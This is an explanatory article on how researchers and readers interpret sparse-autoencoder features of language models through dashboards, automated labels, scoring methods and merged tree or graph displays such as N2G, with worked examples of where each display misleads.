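# How people read visual and written explanations of language-model features

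## Language-model features and the displays people read

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. For language models, much of this work consists of breaking the network's internal activity into features, each of which responds to some pattern in text, and then identifying that pattern. To do this, researchers mostly read text snippets on which the feature activates, a short written label, or a diagram, and form a belief about what the feature does. How good that belief is depends on both the feature and how it is displayed.

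### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer of the network, each token has a long list of numbers, and the network computes the next layer's lists from the current ones. Researchers call the individual entries neurons, at least in certain layers. Some neurons roughly stand for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

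The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns is superposition. The network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as any one passage contains only a few of the patterns. Bricken and colleagues think superposition is only part of the explanation, and they use a small calculation to show why. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron comes on only in A, the network predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens everywhere else, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron comes on in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is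 ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron that responds to both.

So researchers look for directions instead of single neurons. A feature in this sense is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and its activation is the number that says how strongly the pattern is present at a given token. The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

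f = σ(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

Here x is the model's activity at one token. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights W_e, adds a second offset b_e, and applies σ, which in the simplest version replaces every negative number with zero. The result, f, has one entry per feature, and f_i is the activation of feature i. The decoder multiplies its matrix W_d by f. Column i of W_d is the direction of feature i, so this adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its activation. The decoder then adds another offset, b_dec, to produce the reconstruction x̂, which should be close to x. The list f is usually much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activity of 512 neurons as 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely, and as up to 131,072 in others.

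The sparsity comes from training, which minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of all the feature activations, weighted by a constant λ. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that without the second term, the encoder could pass x straight through and learn nothing readable. The second term penalises all activation, so training favours good reconstructions that use few features at a time. The penalty also pushes activations below their proper size, so newer designs get sparsity by other means. TopK SAEs keep the K strongest features and set the rest to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs set every activation under a threshold to zero. None of these methods guarantees that a person can make sense of the features, because the training objective doesn't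 measure that.

### What a dashboard shows

A dashboard is a page that collects the evidence about one feature. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dashboards for models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 4 31B and lets users search over 50 million features and other directions. Its developers warn in *SAE Features*, a guide for newcomers, that a feature page "can seem a little overwhelming at first". The page for feature 20156 in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, is a manageable example.

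The core of any page about a feature is its example contexts, which are snippets of text that activate the feature, with the activating tokens highlighted. Pages generally list the strongest activations first, and this order considerably affects what readers conclude.

The label above them gives a short answer to the same question. One language model labeled feature 20156 "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and another labeled it "dashboard". Only the second label covers a cracked dashboard in an old Volvo. A reader who sees just one of them can't notice the disagreement, and labels often appear alone. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a map of 16,384 features that readers explore by hovering over a point to see its label.

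The activation histogram shows how often the feature activates and how strongly. The density, shown next to it, is the share of tokens with any activation, which is 0.003% for feature 20156. The dashboard draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, so if the density comes from the same prompts, the evidence for this feature comes from fewer than a hundred tokens. Readers can tell from the histogram's shape whether the strongest contexts are typical. Bricken and colleagues checked this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. It accounts for only 25% of the feature's weakest activations and 98% of those above 5. Someone who read only the strongest examples would think the feature is more specific to Arabic than it is.

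Two further lists, labelled positive and negative logits, give the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely to come next. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a candidate token. The positive list for feature 20156 runs from "Dashboard" at 2.17 down through spelling variants to "Dash" at 1.12. The negative list includes "EconPapers", "wine" and "bite", none stronger than −0.36. The negative list is probably noise, but it has the same layout and number of entries as the positive one, with no note telling newcomers to ignore it. The numbers are also approximate, because they come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights. This method is nearly exact in a one-layer model, but in a deep model it leaves out everything the later layers do. To check that a feature matters on a particular text, Bricken and colleagues set its activation to zero and underlined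 the tokens whose predictions changed. Removing the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens harder to predict and a full stop easier to predict.

Neuronpedia also has a box for testing custom text. It is the only part of the page where a reader can try a near miss, a text that resembles the example contexts but does not activate the feature. The rest of a standard dashboard shows where the feature is active, and the reader has to infer where it stops being active. Some newer displays instead merge many example contexts into a single tree or graph.

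### Where labels come from

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models do it. The method dates to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, before SAEs were in common use. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarize the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model under study, GPT-2 XL (the subject model), and kept the 20 texts with the highest activations for each neuron. The explainer model, GPT-4, received those texts with their activations and wrote a short label. An evaluator model, also GPT-4, then received the label and a text without activations, and predicted the activation at every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

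Most labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or better, and OpenAI judged that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. The low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves, since a neuron with four unrelated triggers has no good short label. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718 when the OpenAI team searched for directions in one layer instead. The search optimised for that score, so the second figure is somewhat inflated.

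Current pipelines follow the same basic steps but change the details. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show the open model Llama 3.1 70B forty snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, at a cost of about $200 per million features. They found that labels based only on the strongest contexts are concise and specific but miss much of the feature's weaker activity, while labels based on the full range of activation strengths are sometimes too broad to mean anything. A person reading a dashboard is in the same position as the explainer model, since they also see only the snippets chosen for them.

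One of Neuronpedia's current labelling methods, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives a small commercial model 24 tokens around each peak in a feature's activation, plus the ten tokens that the feature most promotes. Another, *np_max-act-logits*, imitates how Anthropic labelled features in its diagrams of model computation. The labels vary a lot in quality. Recent ones from the first method include "browser developer tools" and "garnishes or decorations", but also "study what", which appears beside a snippet naming a restaurant in Modena. In one case the labelling model gave no final answer, and several hundred words of its working notes appear in place of the label.

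He and colleagues depart further from the original method by feeding a feature's direction straight into a language model. The model proposes several labels, another model writes texts from each one, and training rewards the labels whose texts activate the feature. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from it produced an activation of zero. The trained explainer's label named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and its text activated the feature strongly. By this test, the default Neuronpedia labels for one layer of the model scored 21%, GPT-5's labels 39%, and the trained explainer's 46%. The explainer was trained on nearly the same test, so the comparison with GPT-5 is less informative than the low score of the default labels, which are the ones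 people read.

### What the automatic scores measure

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the evaluator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues therefore introduced five scores that take less, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, the evaluator uses the label to predict which whole texts in a set activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the evaluator judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes.

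EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. The narrow label's error is easy to see because it misses "stop" after "won't". The broad label can score well in simulation because predicting activation on every "stop" still correlates with the feature's real activations. It can also score well in detection if the non-activating texts are a random sample, because hardly any of them contain "stop". An overbroad label loses points only if the test includes near misses, such as texts where "stop" follows other words.

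Recent evidence gives reason to doubt scores for single features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two models in which choices about the test procedure changed scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw of example contexts accounted for 59% of the variance and SAE design for less than 7%. Averages over many features were fairly stable, but for simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed. This is in some tension with the finding of Paulo and colleagues that fuzzing agreed better with human ratings than simulation or detection did. The two groups used different models and samples, and it isn't clear which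 difference matters.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 Small. Each test has twenty activating and five non-activating snippets. Because of how the code places the marks, the non-activating snippets have 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9. A rule that ignores the label and the text, and checks only whether the number of marks is typical of a non-activating snippet, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen found no sign that those models were counting marks, and does not show that published rankings are wrong. The result shows only that a high score on these tests is not, by itself, evidence that the label is right.

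A stricter test treats the label as a claim that the neuron activates on all the texts the label describes and no others. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues applied this test to OpenAI's original labels and found high error rates even among those with the highest scores.

### Four ways to measure a reader's understanding

All of these scores use a language model as the reader, and studies with people are scarcer. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) observe that human evaluation is less common in this field than in neighbouring ones. They suspect this is because it is costly and because researchers have mostly written explanations for other experts. Participants in the existing studies do quite different tasks.

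Some studies have people predict whether a feature activates on texts they have not seen. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a variant in which people pick out the one text in a group that does not activate the feature. Studies can also have people write their own texts, some meant to activate the feature and some meant not to, and run them through the model. People can also rate labels. Paulo and colleagues used a four-point scale, where the lowest score meant the label was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it described the tokens' activation. Finally, a study can show people two labels or two displays and ask which they prefer.

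Prediction and writing measure comprehension, or how well a person can tell what activates the feature and what doesn't, while ratings and preferences measure how good the display seems. The two can differ. Suppose a feature activates on the word "cup" whenever an amount comes just before it, and on nothing else. Such phrases appear mostly in recipes, so the top ten contexts are all recipes, and the explainer model writes "cooking measurements". A reader studies the page and then sees four new texts.

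| New text | Reader's prediction | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| Stir in one cup of rice | Activates | Activates |
| Add two tablespoons of butter | Activates | Does not activate |
| Tip half a cup of gravel into the fish tank | Does not activate | Activates |
| The cup slipped and broke | Does not activate | Does not activate |

The reader gets two out of four right, the score expected from guessing. The same reader could still reasonably rate the label highly, because a rating measures how well the label fits the contexts on the page, and it fits all ten, which don't include the butter and gravel examples. A preference question has the same problem, and many people would also choose "cooking measurements" over "the word cup after an amount, in any subject" because it is shorter and more natural.

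Replacing two of the recipes with the gravel and a cup of engine oil makes the contexts look less coherent and probably lowers the rating. But it improves readers' predictions, because they can now see that cooking was incidental. A study that chose between the two pages by rating would then pick the one that leads to worse predictions.

Prediction and writing tests can also mislead if they are too easy. If the four texts had been two recipes that mention cups and two sentences about trains, the reader would have scored 100% with the same wrong belief. A reader asked to write texts could offer "Add one cup of milk" and "The train was late" and be right both times. The mistake shows only when the test includes a case like the tablespoons or the gravel.

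## Methods for merging example contexts into a single view

To find what the ten recipe excerpts containing "cup" have in common, a reader has to compare them line by line. A merged view combines the excerpts into one diagram, where shared words appear once and differences appear as branches. A good diagram makes it easy to see that an amount always comes just before "cup", but a poor one can hide how many excerpts support each branch or include phrases that appear in none of them. Researchers also condense examples by sorting them into groups or by writing labels in a pattern language (semantic regexes), but neither method produces a diagram.

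### Trees of words

Most merging methods follow the same five steps. They choose some contexts, drop the tokens that make no difference to the feature, line up the remaining tokens on the activating token, merge what the contexts share, and draw the result. Dropping and merging matter most because both discard information.

The drawing style goes back to the word tree, a tool for exploring books and speeches that Wattenberg and Viégas (2008) presented in *The Word Tree, an Interactive Visual Concordance*. A user types a word or phrase, which becomes the root of the tree, and the words that follow it in the text become branches. In *Romeo and Juliet*, "be" always follows "if love", so its tree has a single branch, which then splits into "rough" and "blind". Font size grows with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word's area on the screen is roughly proportional to its frequency.

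Wattenberg and Viégas kept punctuation and common words such as "the", because leaving them out can group phrases that mean different things. Many users disagreed, and their most common request was an option to ignore punctuation. The tree does drop rare branches, because showing them all would leave almost none readable. In the King James Bible, 3,604 different words follow "the", and the second most common, "son", accounts for only 2.3% of cases. The tree keeps only branches with at least 1% of the total, so viewers can't tell the true proportions. This is acceptable for someone exploring the Bible, but someone studying a feature could miss the one context, such as the cup of gravel, that shows cooking was incidental.

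Some users also wanted to see the words before and after the search term together, since the tree shows only one side at a time. This limitation matters less for features in GPT-style models, because the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A tree that runs backwards from the activating token can therefore cover everything that could have caused the activation.

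### Four phrases as a list, a tree and a graph

Suppose a feature activates on "hand" in four contexts: "on the other hand", "in the other hand", "on the one hand" and "on the left hand". The list has 16 words. A tree read backwards from "hand" has 11 entries, with the number of contexts in brackets:

```
hand (4)
├─ other (2)
│  └─ the (2)
│     ├─ on (1)
│     └─ in (1)
├─ one (1)
│  └─ the (1)
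│     └─ on (1)
└─ left (1)
   └─ the (1)
      └─ on (1)
```

Each path from "hand" to the end of a branch is one of the four phrases. But branches never rejoin after they split, so "the" appears in three places, and a reader has to look at all of them to see that every phrase contains it. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, ran into this problem while designing GROVE, a tool that merges many answers from a language model to the same prompt. Word trees were easy to read, but the answers often diverged and then returned to the same wording, which a tree can't show, so the researchers switched to a graph.

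A graph can give each word a single place and link it to the word that comes next:

```
on (3) ─┐            ┌─ other (2) ─┐
        ├─ the (4) ──┼─ one (1) ───┼─ hand (4)
in (1) ─┘            └─ left (1) ──┘
```

This takes only seven entries and shows that "the" is in every phrase. But two words lead into "the" and three follow it, so the graph contains 2 × 3 = 6 phrases, although only four occurred. The extra two are "in the one hand" and "in the left hand". Because all four contexts pass through the same "the", the graph doesn't show that "in" occurred only with "other". Either extra phrase might activate the feature or might be a near miss, and the diagram would look the same. Longer contexts make this worse. If four contexts each have a different word in each of three places, with a shared word between one place and the next, the graph contains 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths.

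GROVE deals with this by drawing every text as its own continuous line. In the example, four lines would run through "the", and a reader could follow the one from "in" to "other". This works for short texts with similar wording, but the lines tangle when the texts are long or very different. Reif and colleagues show one graph of stories about Seattle that they call unreadable.

GROVE also merges words that are similar in meaning. It gives each pair of words a similarity score, subtracts 0.05 for each position of difference between their places in the two texts, and merges them if the result is above 0.5 and the merge would not create a loop. For very common words, it compares the neighbouring words instead. Merging similar words makes sense for summarising a model's answers, but it would be risky for features. If "cup" and "mug" shared an entry and the feature activated only on "cup", the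 diagram would wrongly show "mug" as a trigger too.

The table compares these displays and another kind of graph, which links all words that occur near each other, not just adjacent ones.

| Display | Word order | Frequency | Wider context |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Kept | Readers have to count | Kept to the end of each snippet |
| Backward tree | Kept along each branch | Shown for each branch, but one word's total may be split over several | Kept only as far back as the branches go |
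| Graph of neighbouring words | Kept from one word to the next | Shown for words and links, lost for whole phrases | Lost where contexts share a word, since beginnings and endings can mix |
| Graph of nearby words | Lost | Shown for words and pairs of words | Nearby words appear, but not which snippet they came from |

### Finding the tokens that matter

The hand phrases were already short, but real contexts can be hundreds of tokens long, and most of those tokens have no effect on the activation. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, N2G, that uses experiments to find the ones that do. The paper applied N2G to the neurons of a six-layer language model, but the method needs only an activation at each token, so it also works for SAE features.

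N2G starts with the texts in the model's training data that activate the neuron most strongly. In each text, it keeps only the token with the highest activation, then puts the preceding tokens back one at a time, from right to left, until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.

Some tokens in that run may be there only because they sit between two important ones. To find them, N2G replaces each token in turn with a meaningless padding token and measures the activation again. An earlier version of the paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), defines a token's importance as the share of the activation that disappears when padding takes the token's place:

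importance = 1 − (activation with padding) / (original activation)

If the activation falls from 8 to 1, the importance is 0.875, and if it falls only to 6, the importance is 0.25. The earlier version counts a token as important if this value is above 0.75, a threshold that Foote and colleagues chose because it worked well in practice.

The third step looks for triggers that the original texts don't contain. N2G hides each important token and has DistilBERT, a small language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, suggest replacements. N2G then runs each new text through the model under study and keeps those where the activation is more than half of the original. One neuron, for example, activates on "except" after "everyone" and a few other words. N2G discards the remaining variants, although many must be near misses that would be useful to a reader, since they differ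 from an activating text by a single plausible word.

Finally, N2G stores the surviving texts in a trie, a tree in which sequences share a branch until they differ. The activating token comes first, followed by the earlier tokens in reverse order, as in the hand tree. Unimportant tokens become placeholders that match anything. The end of each path holds the activation of the text it came from, divided by the neuron's maximum. To predict the activation at a token in a new text, N2G works backwards from that token and looks for complete paths that match. It returns the highest activation stored on those paths, or zero if none match.

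N2G shows people a simplified version of the trie. It removes the placeholders and merges identical tokens at the same depth, then colours activating tokens red and context tokens blue, with brighter colours for stronger activation or greater importance. For the four hand phrases, if every token passed the importance threshold, the trie would be the 11-entry tree and the drawing would be the seven-entry graph. The trie would predict an activation for four phrases, but a reader following the lines in the drawing would expect it for six.

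Removing the placeholders also changes the meaning. A neuron in layer 4 responds to "category: reptiles" when "idae" occurs at varying distances earlier in the text, as in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for the gecko family. A path in the trie has a fixed number of placeholders, so it matches only distances that occurred in the examples N2G processed. The drawing doesn't show distance, so a reader would probably assume that it doesn't matter and predict the neuron's response better than the trie does.

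The drawings also make it easy to spot neurons with several unrelated triggers, which appear as separate pieces. One neuron's graph has separate pieces for a Dutch phrase, variations on "a fun, over the top" and a Swedish phrase. In a list, these contexts would be mixed together. A computer can also search the graphs. Foote and colleagues looked for tokens that appear both as context and as trigger, and found a neuron that responds to almost any repeated sequence. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs share more than 90% of their tokens.

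### How well the graphs predict activations

The trie produces a number for every token, so researchers can check it against the real neuron. Foote and colleagues took the 20 strongest texts for each neuron, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted a token as activating if it reached at least half of the neuron's maximum. Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, recall is the share of real activations that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

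Two simple lookup tables served as baselines for N2G. The first predicts an activation on any token that activated the neuron in the first ten texts, regardless of context. The second also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

| Method | Layer 0 precision | Layer 0 recall | Layer 0 F1 | Layer 5 precision | Layer 5 recall | Layer 5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
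| Token only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

N2G has the best F1 in every layer, but its advantage shrinks with depth. In the last layer, more than 60% of its predicted activations are wrong for the average neuron. Foote and colleagues think this is because neurons in later layers respond to more abstract concepts, which many different words can express, and ten texts are too few to cover them. These neurons also need more context before they activate. The earlier version of the paper found the same decline in a sample of 50 neurons per layer, with F1 falling from 0.74 to 0.42.

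The test is also fairly narrow. All 20 texts are among the strongest-activating in the training data, so the scores provide little information about weaker activations, which can be quite different, as the Arabic feature showed. The scores also don't measure how often a graph would predict an activation in ordinary text, where the trigger words may appear in contexts that N2G never processed.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided part of this problem by applying a modified N2G to SAE features. They built each graph from up to 16 activations drawn at random, regardless of strength, and used another 16 to measure recall. They also added padding at the start of each text to check whether the feature depended on absolute position. They used N2G because measuring precision with a trie takes far less compute than simulation with GPT-4.

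Gao and colleagues show two features in detail. One activates in contexts such as "play pranks", "Wine Puns" and "President Prankster", and its N2G graph has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The other activates on digits in dates, chat timestamps and serial numbers. Its graph has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so nearly all the activations it predicts are wrong and it misses nearly all the real ones. This feature's activating tokens rarely repeat exactly, and N2G has no way to express "digits inside a longer code", though the feature isn't obviously harder for a person to describe than the first. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method captures only very simple patterns.

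They mostly used the scores to compare SAEs. Graphs for TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall of graphs for standard features, with slightly lower precision. So a low score can mean the graph is poor or that the feature has no simple pattern for a graph to show.

None of these experiments tested people reading the graphs. The scores measure how well a program predicts activations by matching tokens in the trie. A person who sees "category: reptiles" and "idae" can generalise to distances and wordings that the trie would miss, but a person reading the hand graph can also combine "in" with "left" and predict wrongly. Readers' precision could therefore be higher or lower than the program's 0.67.

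### Grammar and co-occurrence

N2G treats a context as a sequence, so it can miss that "on the other hand" and "on the other, weaker hand" have the same structure. A class project at Brown University, whose code rkique published as *Syntax-based Contextual Visualizations for SAE & LLM Interpretability*, instead uses a program to identify each context's syntactic dependencies, the grammatical links between words. In both phrases, "the" and "other" depend on "hand", and "hand" depends on "on", regardless of how many words come between them.

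The project produced three views to supplement the usual list of contexts. The joint view puts individual contexts side by side with their grammatical links, and readers can turn on part-of-speech tags or show the inactive tokens. It keeps the wording of each context because it doesn't merge them, but readers still have to find the pattern themselves. The second view merges common contexts into a branching tree and combines matching subtrees where it can. Parts of this tree overlapped on the screen. The third view fixed this by spacing words evenly and showing mainly which ones occur together, to give an overall picture of the feature's contexts.

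Over the course of the project, the merged view became easier to lay out but kept less of each sentence. rkique reports no evaluation of any of the views, by computer or with readers, so it is unclear whether the last one is also easier to understand. The grammatical links come from a program that analyses English, not from the language model, so a link between two words is no evidence that the feature depends on either of them. N2G's importance scores do provide such evidence, because they come from changing the text and measuring the effect.

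Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, extended the co-occurrence approach by building a graph for each of 2,048 features from an SAE on GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they found up to 200 places where its activation was above its median and took a window of tokens around each. The 30 most frequent tokens in those windows became the graph's nodes. Two tokens were linked if they occurred together in at least three windows, and the link's weight was the number of times they did.

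These links join any two tokens in the same window, so the result is quite different from the seven-entry hand graph. If we treat each hand phrase as one window and ignore the minimum of three, "in" links to "the", "other" and "hand", but not to "one" or "left". A reader who checked every pair could work out that "in the left hand" never occurred. But the links have no direction, so the graph no longer shows that "on" comes before "the", and a full graph of 30 tokens can have 435 links to check.

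With the minimum restored, only the links between "on", "the" and "hand" remain, since those are the only pairs that occur together three times. "Other", "one" and "left", the words that distinguish the phrases, lose all their links. A real feature would have more contexts than this (the method requires at least five), but any cutoff favours common words over rare ones. The method also has no step for dropping irrelevant tokens. A frequent word near the activation gets into the graph whether or not it affects the feature, and so can words that come after the activating token, which cannot have affected the activation.

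### Comparing features by the shape of their graphs

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues built the graphs mainly to compare features with one another, which is also the purpose of two-dimensional maps of many features. They adapted a technique based on Weisfeiler and Lehman's 1968 method for checking whether two graphs have the same structure. The technique gives every entry a label, then repeatedly updates it using the labels of its neighbours. After a few rounds, each label reflects both the entry and its surroundings, and two graphs with similar collections of labels probably have similar shapes.

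In this version, the starting label of a token is log(1 + c), where c is the total weight of its links, rounded into one of 64 bins. In the hand example without the cutoff, "the" and "hand" both have c = 12, so they get the same label. "In", "one" and "left" all have c = 3 and also share a label. Three times, the program replaces each label with a weighted average of the neighbours' labels. It then counts how many tokens have each label. The similarity of features i and j is

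K_ij / √(K_ii K_jj)

where K_ij comes from multiplying the two features' counts label by label and adding up the results. The words themselves play no part in this. Four phrases about feet with the same pattern of repetition would produce exactly the same graph, as far as the program is concerned. This is deliberate, because the goal was to find features that have a similar structure but different vocabulary.

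To test the method, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues sorted the features into ten clusters. They also labeled each feature by whether its most frequent tokens were mainly symbols, mainly letters, mainly digits or mixed. Purity is the share of features whose type matches the most common type in their cluster. They repeated the clustering with two simpler measures of similarity, one based on the features' directions in the SAE's decoder and the other on counts of each feature's most frequent tokens.

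| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Purity of clusters with mostly alphabetic features |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the co-occurrence graph | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder direction | 0.754 | 0.000 (no such cluster) |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The overall purity for graphs is only slightly higher than if every feature were put in one cluster. About 75.4% of the features are of the symbol type, so that single cluster would have a purity of 0.754, and the graphs improve on it by about a dozen features out of 2,048. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues put more weight on the second column, where graphs found a group that decoder directions missed. But that group is a single cluster of 161 features, of which 83 are alphabetic, and simple token counts did better in that column too.

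There is some evidence that the links contribute. The alphabetic cluster disappeared when the researchers kept only the labels, and also when they replaced the undirected links with an approximation of word order. All of the roughly 79,000 tokens of text came from templates in 13 styles, from Python code to Japanese, so the repeated patterns may be stronger than in natural text. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts, which seems fair, and say that people still need to validate the groups. Purity measures whether features with similar graphs contain similar characters, not whether someone can tell from a graph what activates the feature.

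### Trees without example contexts

One tool for SAEs on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, builds a tree from a feature's weights alone. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The tool replaces the embedding of a rarely used token with one that points in the feature's direction, at about the usual distance from the average embedding. It then prompts the model to complete a sentence that begins "A typical definition of", followed by the altered token.

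At each step, the tool follows the five most likely next tokens, ending a branch when the combined probability of its tokens falls below a cutoff. The result looks like a word tree, but its branches are possible definitions generated by the model, not text in which the feature was active. The tree contained clearly relevant definitions for a feature that activates on mental images and insights, but the definitions had limited relevance for one that activates on mentions of short remarks, and changing the settings didn't help.

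The same tool can list the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the feature's direction. Ranking by distance alone is useless, because tokens near the average embedding are close to almost everything and appear in every list. The tool therefore divides each token's distance from the feature by its distance from the average and ranks tokens by the result. This works well for features tied to a particular word or string. For example, the list for a feature that activates on "de" consists mostly of tokens that contain "de". The list for a feature that activates on years written as numbers includes "years", "decades" and "historic" but hardly any numbers, because "94" is a year only in the right context and the list shows each token without context.

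Both methods could in principle correct the bias of example contexts, because they don't depend on which texts someone selected. But their output depends on several settings, and the best values differ from feature to feature. People usually judge a setting by whether the output matches the example contexts. A match is weak evidence when there are many settings to try, and it is the wrong goal when a feature's contexts are misleading.

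### Patterns that activating contexts do not reveal

Lists, trees and graphs of activating contexts can't show that a word prevents activation, because they don't include texts in which the word has this effect. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied this in GPT-2 Small. They trained SAEs on the output of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and used the weights to identify which pairs of tokens raise or lower each feature.

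The simplest rules they found are pairs such as "If … then", where the feature activates on "then" if "If" came earlier. N2G can express these with placeholders, at least for distances that appear in its examples. Another kind, which they call an absence rule, requires that something did not come earlier. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "English" activates on "speaks" after the name of any Canadian city except Montreal. A tree of its contexts would have branches for Vancouver, Toronto and Calgary. A reader would reasonably conclude that any Canadian city will do, because the tree doesn't show whether Montreal is missing because it prevents activation or because it wasn't in the examples.

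Such rules seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues' estimates range from over a quarter of features in the first layer to a majority of the features they checked. These estimates are rough because they come from searching the weights for a token that attracts more attention than the trigger and lowers the feature's activation. But texts that contained both the trigger and such a token did tend to have lower activations.

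Rules extracted from the weights can also be hard to read. Most features needed around 100 simple rules for a good description, and features in higher layers needed more and were still harder to predict. A tree with 100 branches might be accurate, but probably no one could take it in. The test was also easy, because the rules only had to separate each feature's 100 strongest contexts from 100 random texts in which it was inactive, and few random texts closely resemble the contexts that activate a feature.

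Friedman and colleagues also found a few features that depend on counting, which activate only if one word has occurred more often than another. A patient reader could count the words in a list of full contexts, but a co-occurrence graph can't show these counts because it has one entry for each word, no matter how often the word occurs in a text.

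## Computational tests of what a display leaves out

Every display shows only a few dozen contexts out of thousands. Researchers can measure what it leaves out by running more text through the model and comparing the feature's behaviour there with what the display shows. In a few of these tests, researchers or annotators judged texts, but in none did participants read a display and then predict what the feature does. The tests can therefore show that a display would mislead a careful reader, but not how often it misleads real readers.

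### Which contexts the display shows

The best-known warning about example contexts, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), predates SAEs. It lists the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron it examined in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list on its own looks like good evidence of what the neuron does.

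To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and only 14% of the random sets. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

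Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other, so they have something in common whether or not the direction represents anything. Another collection has different sentences at its edge, so it shows a different pattern. A few patterns held more widely. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

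SAE features are active much more rarely than BERT neurons, so the result may not carry over directly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a related worry by training SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The rest of each SAE still learned from data, so its features may respond to real patterns in text. But a high average label score is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

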